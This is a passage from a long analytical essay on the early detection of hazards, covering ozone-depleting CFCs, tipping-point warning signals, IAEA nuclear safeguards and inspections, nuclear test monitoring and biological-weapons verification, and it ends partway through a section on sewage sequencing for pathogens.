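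In May 1985, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported a far greater loss of ozone than had been forecast. October ozone levels above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by a third, from about 300 Dobson units (the standard measure of the ozone layer's thickness) in the 1960s to about 200 in 1984. The forecasts had left out chemical reactions on cloud particles in the polar winter, which make chlorine much more destructive.

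A NASA satellite had been recording the same decline, but the processing software flagged readings below 180 units as probable errors, and NASA's scientists had not published the finding when the British paper appeared. The British team used a much older kind of instrument, at a station that had taken the same measurements since the 1950s.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit CFCs, in 1987, thirteen years after the first warning but only two years after anyone knew how bad the damage was. The delay was survivable because ozone loss builds up over decades. It still did harm, because CFCs stay in the air for a long time and scientists don't expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover fully until about the 2060s.

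The treaty later made monitoring much easier. By 2010, it had banned almost all production of CFCs, so the concentration of CFC-11, once widely used to make insulating foam, should have kept falling steadily. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that the decline had slowed by about half since 2012. Their best explanation was that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, even though countries were reporting almost no production.

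Campaigners and journalists soon found Chinese foam makers using the gas. In 2019, a second team used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their level before the rise.

This worked partly because CFC-11 has no known natural source and new production was almost entirely illegal, which left few innocent explanations to rule out, chiefly leaks from old foam and equipment. The gas also lasts for decades and spreads around the world, so a small network of stations could detect the change without factory inspections. In arms control terms, the violation was easy to distinguish from legal emissions, and monitoring it exposed no other secrets. Acting on the violation was easier because the treaty already defined what counted as one and manufacturers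 had substitutes.

Detection still took more than five years, and scientists never located the source of much of the increase. This was tolerable because the gas does its damage slowly, but it would not be tolerable with a contagious pathogen.

### Critical slowing down

The ozone researchers knew what to measure because they had a theory of the harm. Another kind of warning may need much less theory. Ecosystems, financial markets and the climate can have tipping points, at which they shift suddenly into a different state. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) argue in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* that many different systems may show the same signs as they approach a tipping point.

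The best-known sign is critical slowing down: as a system nears certain kinds of tipping point, it takes longer to recover from small disturbances. A simple model shows why this is visible in the data:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise

Here *x* is the system's distance from its normal state, and *a* is the fraction of a disturbance that remains one step later. If *a* is 0.5, a disturbance halves in one step. If *a* is 0.9, halving it takes between six and seven steps.

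Slow recovery lets disturbances pile up, so the system swings more widely. If the noise has variance s², and the variance of *x* has settled at some value *V*, then:

V = a²V + s², so V = s²/(1 − a²)

At a = 0.5 the variance is 1.33s², and at a = 0.9 it is 5.26s², about four times as much. Successive values of *x* also become more alike as a rises, because a is the correlation between neighbouring values. An observer can look for both changes in a record of *x* without knowing their cause.

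*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) reports a test on a whole lake. Over three years, the researchers gradually added predatory fish to destabilise the food web and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signs appeared in the altered lake more than a year before the food web finished changing.

#### When there is no signal

Critical slowing down gives warning only when a system gradually approaches certain kinds of tipping point. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, list several ways in which a system can change suddenly without this warning. A large external shock, such as an abrupt increase in fishing, may push the system over the threshold. Conditions may deteriorate too quickly to leave a trend in the data. Random fluctuations may also carry a stable system across the threshold. *No early warning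 signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) concludes that purely random shifts may never be detectable in advance. Many technological accidents probably also happen without this warning, since a stuck valve or a human error is more like a sudden shock than a slow drift.

Even when the conditions are right, the signal can be very weak. Boettiger and Hastings took three sets of data, fitted one model of a stable system and one of a deteriorating system to each, and generated 500 artificial records from every model. They then compared two methods of telling the stable records from the deteriorating ones, allowing each a false alarm rate of 5%:

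| Data | Observations | Collapses caught by rising variance | Collapses caught by comparing fitted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory | 16 | 5.0% | 34% |
| Antarctic ice core, before a glaciation | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

A method that catches 5% of collapses with a 5% false alarm rate is no better than guessing. Using rising variance as a warning sign, catching 90% of collapses in the ice-core data would have meant a false alarm rate of 93%. Comparing models did much better, but the test was favourable to both methods because all the deteriorating records were approaching the kind of tipping point that the methods assume.

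#### Why stable systems set off the alarm

In the equation for the variance, doubling *s*, the typical size of the disturbances, quadruples the variance even if *a* stays the same. A run of bad weather could therefore look like an approaching collapse and cause a false alarm.

Another cause is the way researchers choose their examples. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated populations in unchanging conditions and picked out 266 that had died out by chance. Many showed rising variance and correlation just before the collapse, although nothing had been pushing them towards it. A population needs a run of bad luck to cross the threshold by chance, and such a run looks like slowing down. Researchers who test a warning signal only on famous past collapses will therefore tend to overrate it.

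Boettiger and Hastings recommend repeated experiments, which include the systems that didn't collapse. Turner's inquiries covered only disasters, so they leave out the comparable cases where no disaster followed, and nobody can run repeated experiments on a technological catastrophe.

### How many alarms about technology were false?

Two searches for false alarms about new technologies found few real ones, which undercuts one argument for ignoring weak warnings. When the European Environment Agency was preparing its 2001 study of warnings that governments had ignored, its editors asked industry for examples of governments acting on false alarms and received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), examined 88 alleged false alarms and found four that were really false.

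They found the cases by searching for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", following up references and interviewing experts. A few works, several of them by critics of regulation, supplied most of the list. To count as false, an alarm had to have led to government regulation, and later science had to show with at least "high confidence", meaning 67 to 95%, that the suspected risk wasn't there. The 88 cases divide as follows:

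| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 |
| Regulators never acted | 11 |
| The critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Acting on one risk could create another | 6 |
| The alarm was false | 4 |

The four false alarms concerned swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, the safety of irradiated food and a maize disease. Ozone loss was among the alleged false alarms that turned out to be real.

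Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. The count shows that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable, but it can't show that false alarms are rare, because the 88 cases weren't a random sample of all warnings about technology. The definition of a false alarm also excludes warnings that regulators sensibly ignored, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. That claim was a false alarm in the ordinary sense, and it did harm by leading fewer British parents to vaccinate their children. Some of the 32 unsettled cases may also prove to be false alarms, and Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

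Acting on a warning can be reasonable even if it turns out to be a false alarm. In early 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu virus that resembled the 1918–1919 pandemic virus, and one of them died. The American government decided to vaccinate the whole population, but the expected epidemic never came. About 40 million people received the vaccine before the government stopped the programme because of reports of a rare nerve disease. By mid-December, 107 cases had been reported, including six deaths.

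One government adviser suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. Officials thought distributing it after such a sign would take too long. In 1957, only about a quarter of the doses had reached patients before the outbreaks became massive.

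## How well has monitoring worked for nuclear weapons?

If monitoring works for any dangerous technology, it should work for nuclear weapons. Bomb material is scarce enough for inspectors to track, and most states have accepted close inspection of their nuclear plants. Inspectors also have decades of experience, having made their first visits in 1962.

### How safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, uses accounting, inspections and sensors to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. These checks are called safeguards. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, member countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The treaty exempts five nuclear-armed states from these obligations.

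Each country declares what nuclear material it has, where it keeps it and how its plants are laid out. Plant operators take the amount they started with, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what they find. Any shortfall is called "material unaccounted for". Inspectors check these accounts against their own measurements. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record what moves. Inspectors also compare each plant with its declared design, looking for hidden routes for removing material.

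International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors can't go wherever and whenever they like. Henry Sokolski, a critic of the system, points out in *IAEA Inspections and Safeguards* that countries can reject individual inspectors and usually get at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection. He also cites a 2005 internal IAEA audit, which found that cameras had stopped working for more than 30 hours on 12 occasions over six years. The agency learned of these failures only when inspectors collected the recordings every 90 days.

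### Eight kilograms in a month

In 1977 an expert group proposed numerical goals for safeguards, which the IAEA adopted as guidelines (Cochran, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, 2005). The basic unit is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. It is 8 kg for plutonium, but for uranium it depends on enrichment, the share of uranium-235, which is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains 0.7% and most reactor fuel about 4%. Uranium with 20% or more counts as highly enriched, and a significant quantity is the amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235. Inspectors aim for a 90 to 95% chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity, with a false alarm rate of no more than 5%.

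They also have a deadline, which is supposed to reflect how long a country would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. The table combines the conversion times in the safeguards glossary of the IAEA (2022) with the standard deadlines, which Lyman (2005) lists in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Deadline for detection |
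|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in compounds such as oxides | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, inside spent reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For the most dangerous materials, the deadline falls after the parts could be ready. A country that took plutonium metal the day after an inspection might finish the parts about three weeks before the next one. Cochran finds this gap puzzling. He thinks 7 to 10 days is a realistic estimate for making the parts, because American workers seem to have made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He also thinks even a month is too short for diplomacy, or for the IAEA's staff to report to its board and the board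 to the UN Security Council. In terms of the lead-time condition, detection can use up all the lead time before anyone decides what to do.

These conversion times are a worst case, because they assume that the country has already built its workshops, practised on substitute materials and tested the rest of the bomb. These preparations would probably have left other signs.

The 8 kg figure is disputed too. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg, and Cochran's organisation has argued for cutting the IAEA's figures to about an eighth. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that a change to 4 kg would require inspections about twice as often, at great cost to an agency already short of money. The official amount therefore depends partly on the budget. By Sokolski's figures, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium under safeguards grew from 20 to 420 tonnes between 1984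 and 2019, while the verification budget rose from about $70 million to $160 million.

### What accounting can detect

Suppose that an operator finds less plutonium than the books predict. Someone may have taken it, or the measurements may be slightly off. In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated how large a loss has to be before inspectors can reliably tell the difference. Lyman reports the formula:

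E = 3.29 × s × A

Here *E* is the smallest loss that accounting can reliably detect, *s* is the relative measurement error, and *A* is the amount of plutonium that passes through the plant between full inventories.

The number 3.29 comes from the two error rates. If nothing is missing, the measured shortfall varies around zero in a bell curve with a standard deviation of *sA*. A value drawn from a bell curve lands more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average 5% of the time, so inspectors who want a 5% false alarm rate must set the alarm at 1.645*sA*. If an amount *M* really is missing, the measured shortfall varies around *M* instead. For the alarm to go off 95% of the time, *M* has to be another 1.645 standard deviations above the alarm level:

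M = 1.645sA + 1.645sA = 3.29sA

Miller applied this to Rokkasho, a Japanese plant designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, which means dissolving the fuel and extracting its plutonium. That is roughly 7,480 kg of plutonium a year. With a measurement error of 1% and one inventory a year:

E = 3.29 × 0.01 × 7,480 kg ≈ 246 kg

This is more than 30 significant quantities. With the alarm set at about 123 kg, removing 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 6%.

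Lyman argues that inspectors should accept more false alarms, as people do at airports. That wouldn't make yearly accounting effective at Rokkasho, because to catch 95% of 8 kg thefts, inspectors would have to set the alarm threshold so low that the alarm went off in about 94% of the years when nothing was missing. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman also warn in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (2014) that operators who get too many false alarms may ignore them or switch the system off.

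More frequent inventories would help, because less plutonium passes through the plant between them. With a weekly inventory, *E* falls to about 5 kg. But a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so weekly inventories would leave the plant no time to operate. The alternative is near-real-time accounting, in which operators estimate the material inside the equipment while the plant is running. This detects sudden theft better than slow theft, because a consistent error, such as a meter that reads 1% low every week, does not average out over the year.

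Kuperman and colleagues found no sign that the 1% error had improved since Miller's paper. For a time, the IAEA judged large plants by what they could measure instead of by the 8 kg goal, but it dropped this looser standard in 1991. Lyman suggests the change may have served to conceal how poor the figures were.

#### The case for seals and cameras

Miller's figure is a limit on accounting alone. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research agency of the US Congress, argued in *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) that such figures understate how effective the whole safeguards system is. OTA agreed that accounting alone seemed unable to reliably detect the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium a year from a plant handling much more than 100 tonnes of spent fuel. But a thief also has to get the plutonium out of the building, and seals, cameras and design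 checks block some routes and make others riskier.

The US Office of Technology Assessment admitted that it was hard to say how much assurance measures such as cameras and seals add. Kuperman and colleagues argue that these can't cover much of a reprocessing plant, because it has too many pipes, valves, pumps and tanks. The chance of detecting the theft of 8 kg of plutonium from a plant like Rokkasho, in Japan, is probably well above 6%, but there is no good way to tell whether it is 30% or 90%.

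Most nuclear sites are much easier to safeguard. Fuel at an ordinary power station comes in large assemblies that inspectors can count. Kuperman and colleagues listed only about 25 working plants worldwide that enriched uranium, reprocessed spent fuel or made plutonium fuel. Inspectors have also become much better at monitoring enrichment plants. Since 1995, they have wiped surfaces and analysed the dust. Some particles nearly always escape, so anyone secretly making highly enriched uranium in a declared plant now risks detection. The method doesn't reveal whether a plant is making more low-enriched uranium than its operator declares.

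#### When the books don't balance

An alarm may also lead to a long dispute between inspectors and the plant's operator. At a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, about 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for by 1994. Much of it was probably powder stuck inside the equipment, but the measurements were too rough to rule out the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the equipment open, and the operator resisted until a campaign group made the discrepancy public. The clean-up cost $100 million, and the unexplained amount did not fall below 10 kg until November 1996.

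The best-known failure happened at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant at Sellafield, where nobody was trying to hide anything. A pipe leaked next to one of the two tanks in which staff measured the incoming material. By the time they found the leak in 2005, some 83 cubic metres of liquid had escaped inside the plant. The liquid contained about 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium (nearly 24 significant quantities).

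A leak at the Thorp nuclear plant went unnoticed for about eight months, until accounting staff spotted a discrepancy in March 2005. Confirming the leak took another month. Several safety instruments had been malfunctioning. In 2001, the operator and Euratom, the European inspectorate, had described near-real-time accounting at Thorp as "fully operational". After the leak, the operator said its accounting system wasn't meant to track material in anything like real time. Lyman calls the earlier claim a bluff, and he found no indication that Euratom's inspectors had done any better than the operator.

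Accountants at the Thorp reprocessing plant raised the alarm before any safety instrument did, but the leak had gone unnoticed for eight months. The deadline for detecting a loss of just 8 kg of plutonium, far less than what leaked, was one month. Thorp could handle 1,200 tonnes of fuel a year, 50% more than Rokkasho. If it had run at full capacity with the same 1% error, yearly accounting could have reliably detected only losses of about 370 kg or more, almost twice what leaked.

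### Sites that nobody declares

A government that wants a bomb may prefer building a secret plant to diverting material from an inspected one. Iraq did this before 1991, although it had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and inspectors were visiting its declared sites. After the Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had also been running a large secret weapons programme, partly near buildings they had been inspecting. It had also used a safeguarded reactor to make plutonium from undeclared uranium, though it separated only about 3 grams that way.

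Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had mostly checked the nuclear material that countries declared, as the agency's member states had asked them to. They could request a special inspection elsewhere if they had reason to suspect a site, but they needed the country's permission to enter. The US Office of Technology Assessment concluded that finding undeclared plants probably mattered more than making small improvements to monitoring at declared ones.

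In 1997, the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, which countries can add to their basic safeguards agreement. Countries that adopt it declare more of their nuclear activities and give inspectors access to more places. In return, the IAEA can relax routine inspections once it has concluded that a country has no hidden nuclear work. According to Sokolski, this cuts inspections at ordinary power reactors from four a year to one.

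Kuperman and colleagues worry that this trade weakens checks on known plants while relying on a doubtful ability to find unknown ones. Lyman reports that the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded that the protocol doesn't guarantee inspectors will discover every hidden site. But a country choosing between a declared plant and a secret one will tend to pick whichever is easier, so it makes sense to shift some effort towards secret ones.

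In 1992, inspectors found that North Korea had lied about how much nuclear material it had produced. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Detection had worked well enough, but other governments failed to stop the programme in the fourteen years between the discovery and the test.

#### Centrifuges

The spread of gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate the isotopes, made secret enrichment harder to find. Miller, quoted by Cochran, estimated that a centrifuge plant making about a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium a year would need less than 100 kilowatts of power and about 500 square metres of floor space, or roughly two tennis courts. The machines run under vacuum, so leaks mostly let air in and very little uranium escapes for sensors to detect.

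In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), the physicist R. Scott Kemp reviewed the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that even a developing country might be able to build simple centrifuges on its own. He argued that this undermines export controls as well as inspections, since export controls can stop a country, or at least expose it, only if it has to buy parts abroad. If Kemp is right, most countries lack nuclear weapons mainly because they don't want them.

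Monitoring for nuclear weapons has had mixed results. Outsiders exposed Iran's enrichment plants at Natanz in 2002 and Fordow in 2009, before either had begun operating. But Iran had bought centrifuge technology from a smuggling network, which gave intelligence agencies more to find than a home-grown programme would have. In 2010, North Korea surprised foreign experts by showing a visiting American scientist a hall with what it said were 2,000 centrifuges. Satellites had been photographing the site for years. We also can't tell from the plants that have been discovered how many remain undiscovered.

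### How much checking is enough?

No monitoring system catches everything, so governments have to decide how much risk of cheating they will accept. In the early 1960s, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could pick up many underground explosions but couldn't always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the Western powers wanted inspectors to visit some suspicious sites. By early 1963, the United States was asking for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

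A hypothetical example shows how much difference it makes to have seven inspections a year rather than three. If there were 100 suspicious tremors in a year, one of them was a test, and inspectors chose at random which to visit, three inspections would have a 3% chance of finding the test and seven would have a 7% chance. If ten of the tremors were tests, the chance of catching at least one would be 27% with three inspections and 53% with seven. Good intelligence about where to look would improve all these chances.

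Seven inspections are clearly better than three, but no calculation can show that seven are enough and three aren't. That depends on how much harm a few secret tests would do compared with the tests that would go ahead without a ban. Politics mattered too, because President Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suspected that inspectors would be spies. The two sides never agreed on a number. In August 1963, they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could monitor without inspectors, and they went on testing underground for decades.

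Detection has since improved greatly. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a worldwide network of about 300 working stations, which measure vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and the air, and traces of radioactive material. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017. The first had a yield of less than a kiloton, a small fraction of the Hiroshima bomb's.

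Detecting nuclear tests is probably the clearest success in nuclear monitoring. The shock from an explosion crosses borders, so most monitoring stations can be far from the test site, and they reveal little else that countries want to keep secret. But detecting a test gives only late warning, because a country that has tested a bomb already knows how to make one.

Very small tests are harder to detect, especially if the tester muffles the explosion in a large underground cavity. In February 2026, the United States accused China of having secretly carried out such a test in June 2020. China denied it, and the organisation that runs the network said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. On-site inspections might settle the matter, but the treaty allows them only once it is in force, and it still needs to be ratified by countries including the United States and China.

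### What happens when inspectors lose access

When Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran's stock of uranium with an enrichment of as much as 60% stood at about 441 kg, by the IAEA's estimate. By the agency's calculations, this would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further, according to The Express Tribune (2026). The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but Iran has not said what happened to the uranium, and the IAEA and Western governments believe that much of it survived.

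Inspectors have not entered Iran's bombed nuclear sites since the attacks. By November 2025, they had visited some of the 13 undamaged facilities but none of the seven damaged ones, as Al-Monitor reported in *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025). Another war began in February 2026, with more strikes on nuclear sites. In June, an agreement in principle to end it raised hopes that inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But in the quarter before the IAEA board's November meeting, inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station, as Murphy reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

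By then, the enriched uranium had been out of sight for 17 months, against a goal of one month. The IAEA said in November that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The accounting worked reasonably well while inspectors had access, but it can no longer show whether Iran has diverted any material, so the IAEA's statement doesn't mean that Iran has done so.

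Iran removed cameras and other monitoring equipment in June 2022, and the IAEA (2025) reports that it will not be possible to restore a continuous record of how many centrifuges Iran has made. Inspectors have also never seen a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which they were due to visit on the day the strikes began. A small secret plant would need 60% enriched uranium and centrifuges, and a stock of that uranium is missing and the number of centrifuges is unknown.

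Iran's government says it can't discuss monitoring while the American president is threatening further attacks. It has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and insists that the IAEA keep what it learns confidential, as Liechtenstein reported in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran may well have something to hide, but like Iraq in the 1990s, it would have a reason to refuse even if it didn't, because an attacker could use what inspectors learn about the uranium's location to choose targets.

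The United States and Russia have stopped inspecting each other's nuclear weapons. Their 2010 treaty, New START, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. Satellite images can show missile silos and submarines, but not how many warheads a missile carries. Inspectors could check the number on missiles they picked at short notice, while the hosts kept the warheads covered to protect the design.

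The inspections worked for about nine years, until they stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. They never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. The inspection methods hadn't failed. Each country can still watch the other's launchers from space, but both have missiles with room for more warheads, and satellites wouldn't show them being added.

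## Can a biological threat be seen before people fall ill?

Nuclear inspectors can follow scarce material through a limited number of large plants. Biological weapons work requires neither scarce material nor large plants, so outsiders have often learned of it years late. If a pathogen does get out, it may still be possible to detect it early, because infected people may shed traces of it before doctors see anything unusual.

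### Why biological work leaves few signatures

Medical laboratories have equipment that could serve a weapons programme, and so do factories that grow microbes in tanks called fermenters to make medicines, cheese, beer and biofuels. Smithson points out in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (2025) that the buildings look ordinary from outside, so satellites are of limited use, and that even inside them it is hard to tell peaceful work from military work.

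Accounting, the basis of nuclear safeguards, doesn't help much either, because microbes reproduce. Twenty doublings turn one cell into about a million, so someone could take a trace of a culture without leaving a shortfall.

Biological weapons work also resembles legitimate defence. According to *Pathogens as Weapons* (Koblentz, 2003), the capabilities for developing, producing and testing biological weapons are virtually identical to those of defensive programmes and civilian companies. In 2001, the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a small production facility and tested a Soviet-designed bomblet. The agencies called this defensive research, and they may well have been right, but an inspector who found the same facility and bomblet in a rival country would probably have raised the alarm.

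### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the founders of the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons. In 1971 it had secretly decided to modernise its biological weapons programme, and in 1973 it created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, to do much of the work. By Smithson's account, the programme eventually had 40 to 50 sites and about 65,000 staff. Many Biopreparat sites also made medicines and veterinary products.

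Western governments saw signs of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Aerial photographs from 1957 showed what looked like a military test site on an island in the Aral Sea. But in a 1965 report, American analysts declined to call it a biological weapons site, partly because its layout didn't match that of American test grounds. In 1969, the CIA judged that Soviet commanders were sceptical about biological weapons.

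In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Within a year, American intelligence had accounts from four informants, including a doctor who had talked to colleagues treating the victims, and the symptoms didn't fit the official story. But the United States couldn't prove its suspicions without access to the city. Independent scientists got in only after the Soviet Union collapsed, and they found most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the facility.

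The biggest breakthrough came when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the Biopreparat institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989, seventeen years after the Convention opened for signature. Until then, British and American officials had largely assumed that a country with nuclear weapons wouldn't bother with biological ones. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, but Russia later went back to denying that an offensive programme had existed, as FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* notes.

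War on the Rocks calls most intelligence agencies' record on biological weapons "dismal", while Koblentz (2009) argues that American intelligence on the Soviet programme was better than people commonly think. Both views fit the history. By the 1980s, analysts had linked at least seven military sites to the programme, but they didn't grasp its scale, and the CIA's arms control chief thought their estimates often went beyond the evidence. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to find a smaller programme, because a group of fifty has far fewer potential defectors than a programme involving tens of thousands of people.

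Iraq's programme, with about 500 technical staff, is a more hopeful case. United Nations inspectors arrived after the Gulf War of 1991, found that Iraq had imported far more nutrient for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use, and by 1995 had forced it to admit producing biological agents. Smithson concludes that biological inspections can work, at least when the host has lost a war, is under sanctions and has little power to refuse, though even then they took four years. A decade later the United States raised a false alarm when it told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, which an informant had invented.

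### Aum Shinrikyo's unnoticed attacks

The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Over the previous five years, it had also tried repeatedly to make and spread biological agents, and nobody outside the group recognised what it was doing.

In the summer of 1993, members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult sprayed a liquid containing anthrax bacteria from the roof of their building in the Kameido district of Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell. Local officials visited and collected a sample of the liquid, but treated the matter as a nuisance. The bacteria belonged to a harmless strain, and there is no record of anyone falling ill. The police learned of the attempt from members after the cult's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, and scientists identified the bacteria in the stored sample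 years later.

Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, so its failures suggest that making a biological weapon is harder than the wide availability of equipment implies. The failures are much less reassuring about monitoring. A failed attack is one of the most useful warning signs possible, and this one left witnesses and a physical sample. But there were no patients for disease surveillance to detect, and nobody had a reason to test a bad smell for a weapon.

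### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 and still has no inspectors. It bans biological materials unless someone holds them for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. This wording covers pathogens that nobody has discovered yet, which is useful because biology changes quickly. But it also means an inspector would have to judge why a laboratory is doing its work, as well as what the work is.

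After the treaty was signed, the number of countries suspected of cheating rose from four to at least ten, according to *Arms Control* (1993), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. From 1995, members negotiated a protocol that would have required them to declare certain sites and accept visits. In July 2001, the United States rejected the draft and the talks collapsed. It was the only country in the final round that didn't support the text, according to Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*.

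The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, gave the reasons in a speech published by the US government as International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001). The ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of recognisable factories, which inspectors can list and visit. Mahley said that the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant biological sites, and that the list kept changing. Visits would therefore rarely catch a cheat, but they could expose trade secrets and biodefence work.

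A simple calculation supports the first half of this argument. Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant sites, one of which makes weapons, and inspectors visit 100 at random each year. They have a 1% chance of visiting the weapons site in any year and about a 10% chance over ten years, and they might not recognise what they saw there.

But inspectors would not have had to choose at random, because the draft also provided for investigations of suspicious events. Sverdlovsk would have been an obvious candidate. NTI, an American security organisation, reports that other countries thought the text struck a reasonable balance between inspection and secrecy. Supporters also argued that even a small chance of exposure would deter governments with only a slight interest in these weapons. Koblentz replies that the governments most likely to cheat are deeply dissatisfied ones with a strong interest, and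 that rules protecting honest hosts' secrets would also help dishonest hosts hide theirs. The protocol would probably have been poor at finding hidden programmes, the task on which the United States mainly judged it, but fairly useful once there was something specific to investigate.

Members returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the Convention. By February 2026 they had agreed that the next review conference, in 2027, should create another group to study compliance and verification, according to CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026). They still disagreed about whether to mention legally binding measures and which parts of the Convention should be verified.

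CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that members had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the working group's draft report by the end of the August session. The report could still fail, because any member can block it and agreement on each paragraph is provisional until everyone accepts the whole. Iran and Russia had both raised objections in recent sessions. The final five-day session opened on 7 December 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the session that the Convention still provides no way to verify compliance, and that AI and other advances were making the means to develop biological weapons easier to obtain, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

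Even if the session succeeds, it won't create an inspectorate. The draft would set up one body to follow scientific developments and another to promote cooperation, and would leave verification to the new group. The chair has warned that any measures not ready for the 2027 conference may have to wait for the following one, in 2032.

### Looking for outbreaks in sewage

If nobody detects the work in the laboratory, the next chance to detect the threat comes after a release, when the harm has begun but is still small. Infected people shed genetic material from viruses and bacteria into the sewage, often before they feel ill and sometimes when they never do. One sample from a treatment plant can cover hundreds of thousands of people without any of them having to visit a doctor.

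Most sewage monitoring uses tests for particular pathogens, which can't find one that nobody has thought to look for. Metagenomic sequencing is a broader method in which a laboratory extracts all the genetic material from a sample and reads a random selection of the fragments. Software then compares them with databases of known organisms. The software can flag a dangerous pathogen, a familiar one with signs of engineering, or an unknown sequence that becomes more common every week. Public health staff then have to find out whether anyone is ill and whether the flagged organism is responsible.

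Viruses are hard to detect this way because almost all of the fragments come from something else, mostly harmless bacteria. The American nonprofit SecureBio measures a virus by the share of fragments it accounts for when 1% of people have caught it in a given week, as *Predicting Virus Relative Abundance in Wastewater* explains. The best published estimates come from *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, in which Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues combined data from four sequencing studies with infection estimates for 11 viruses. For the virus that causes COVID-19, the predicted share ranged from about 0.4 to 240 fragments per billion, depending on the study.

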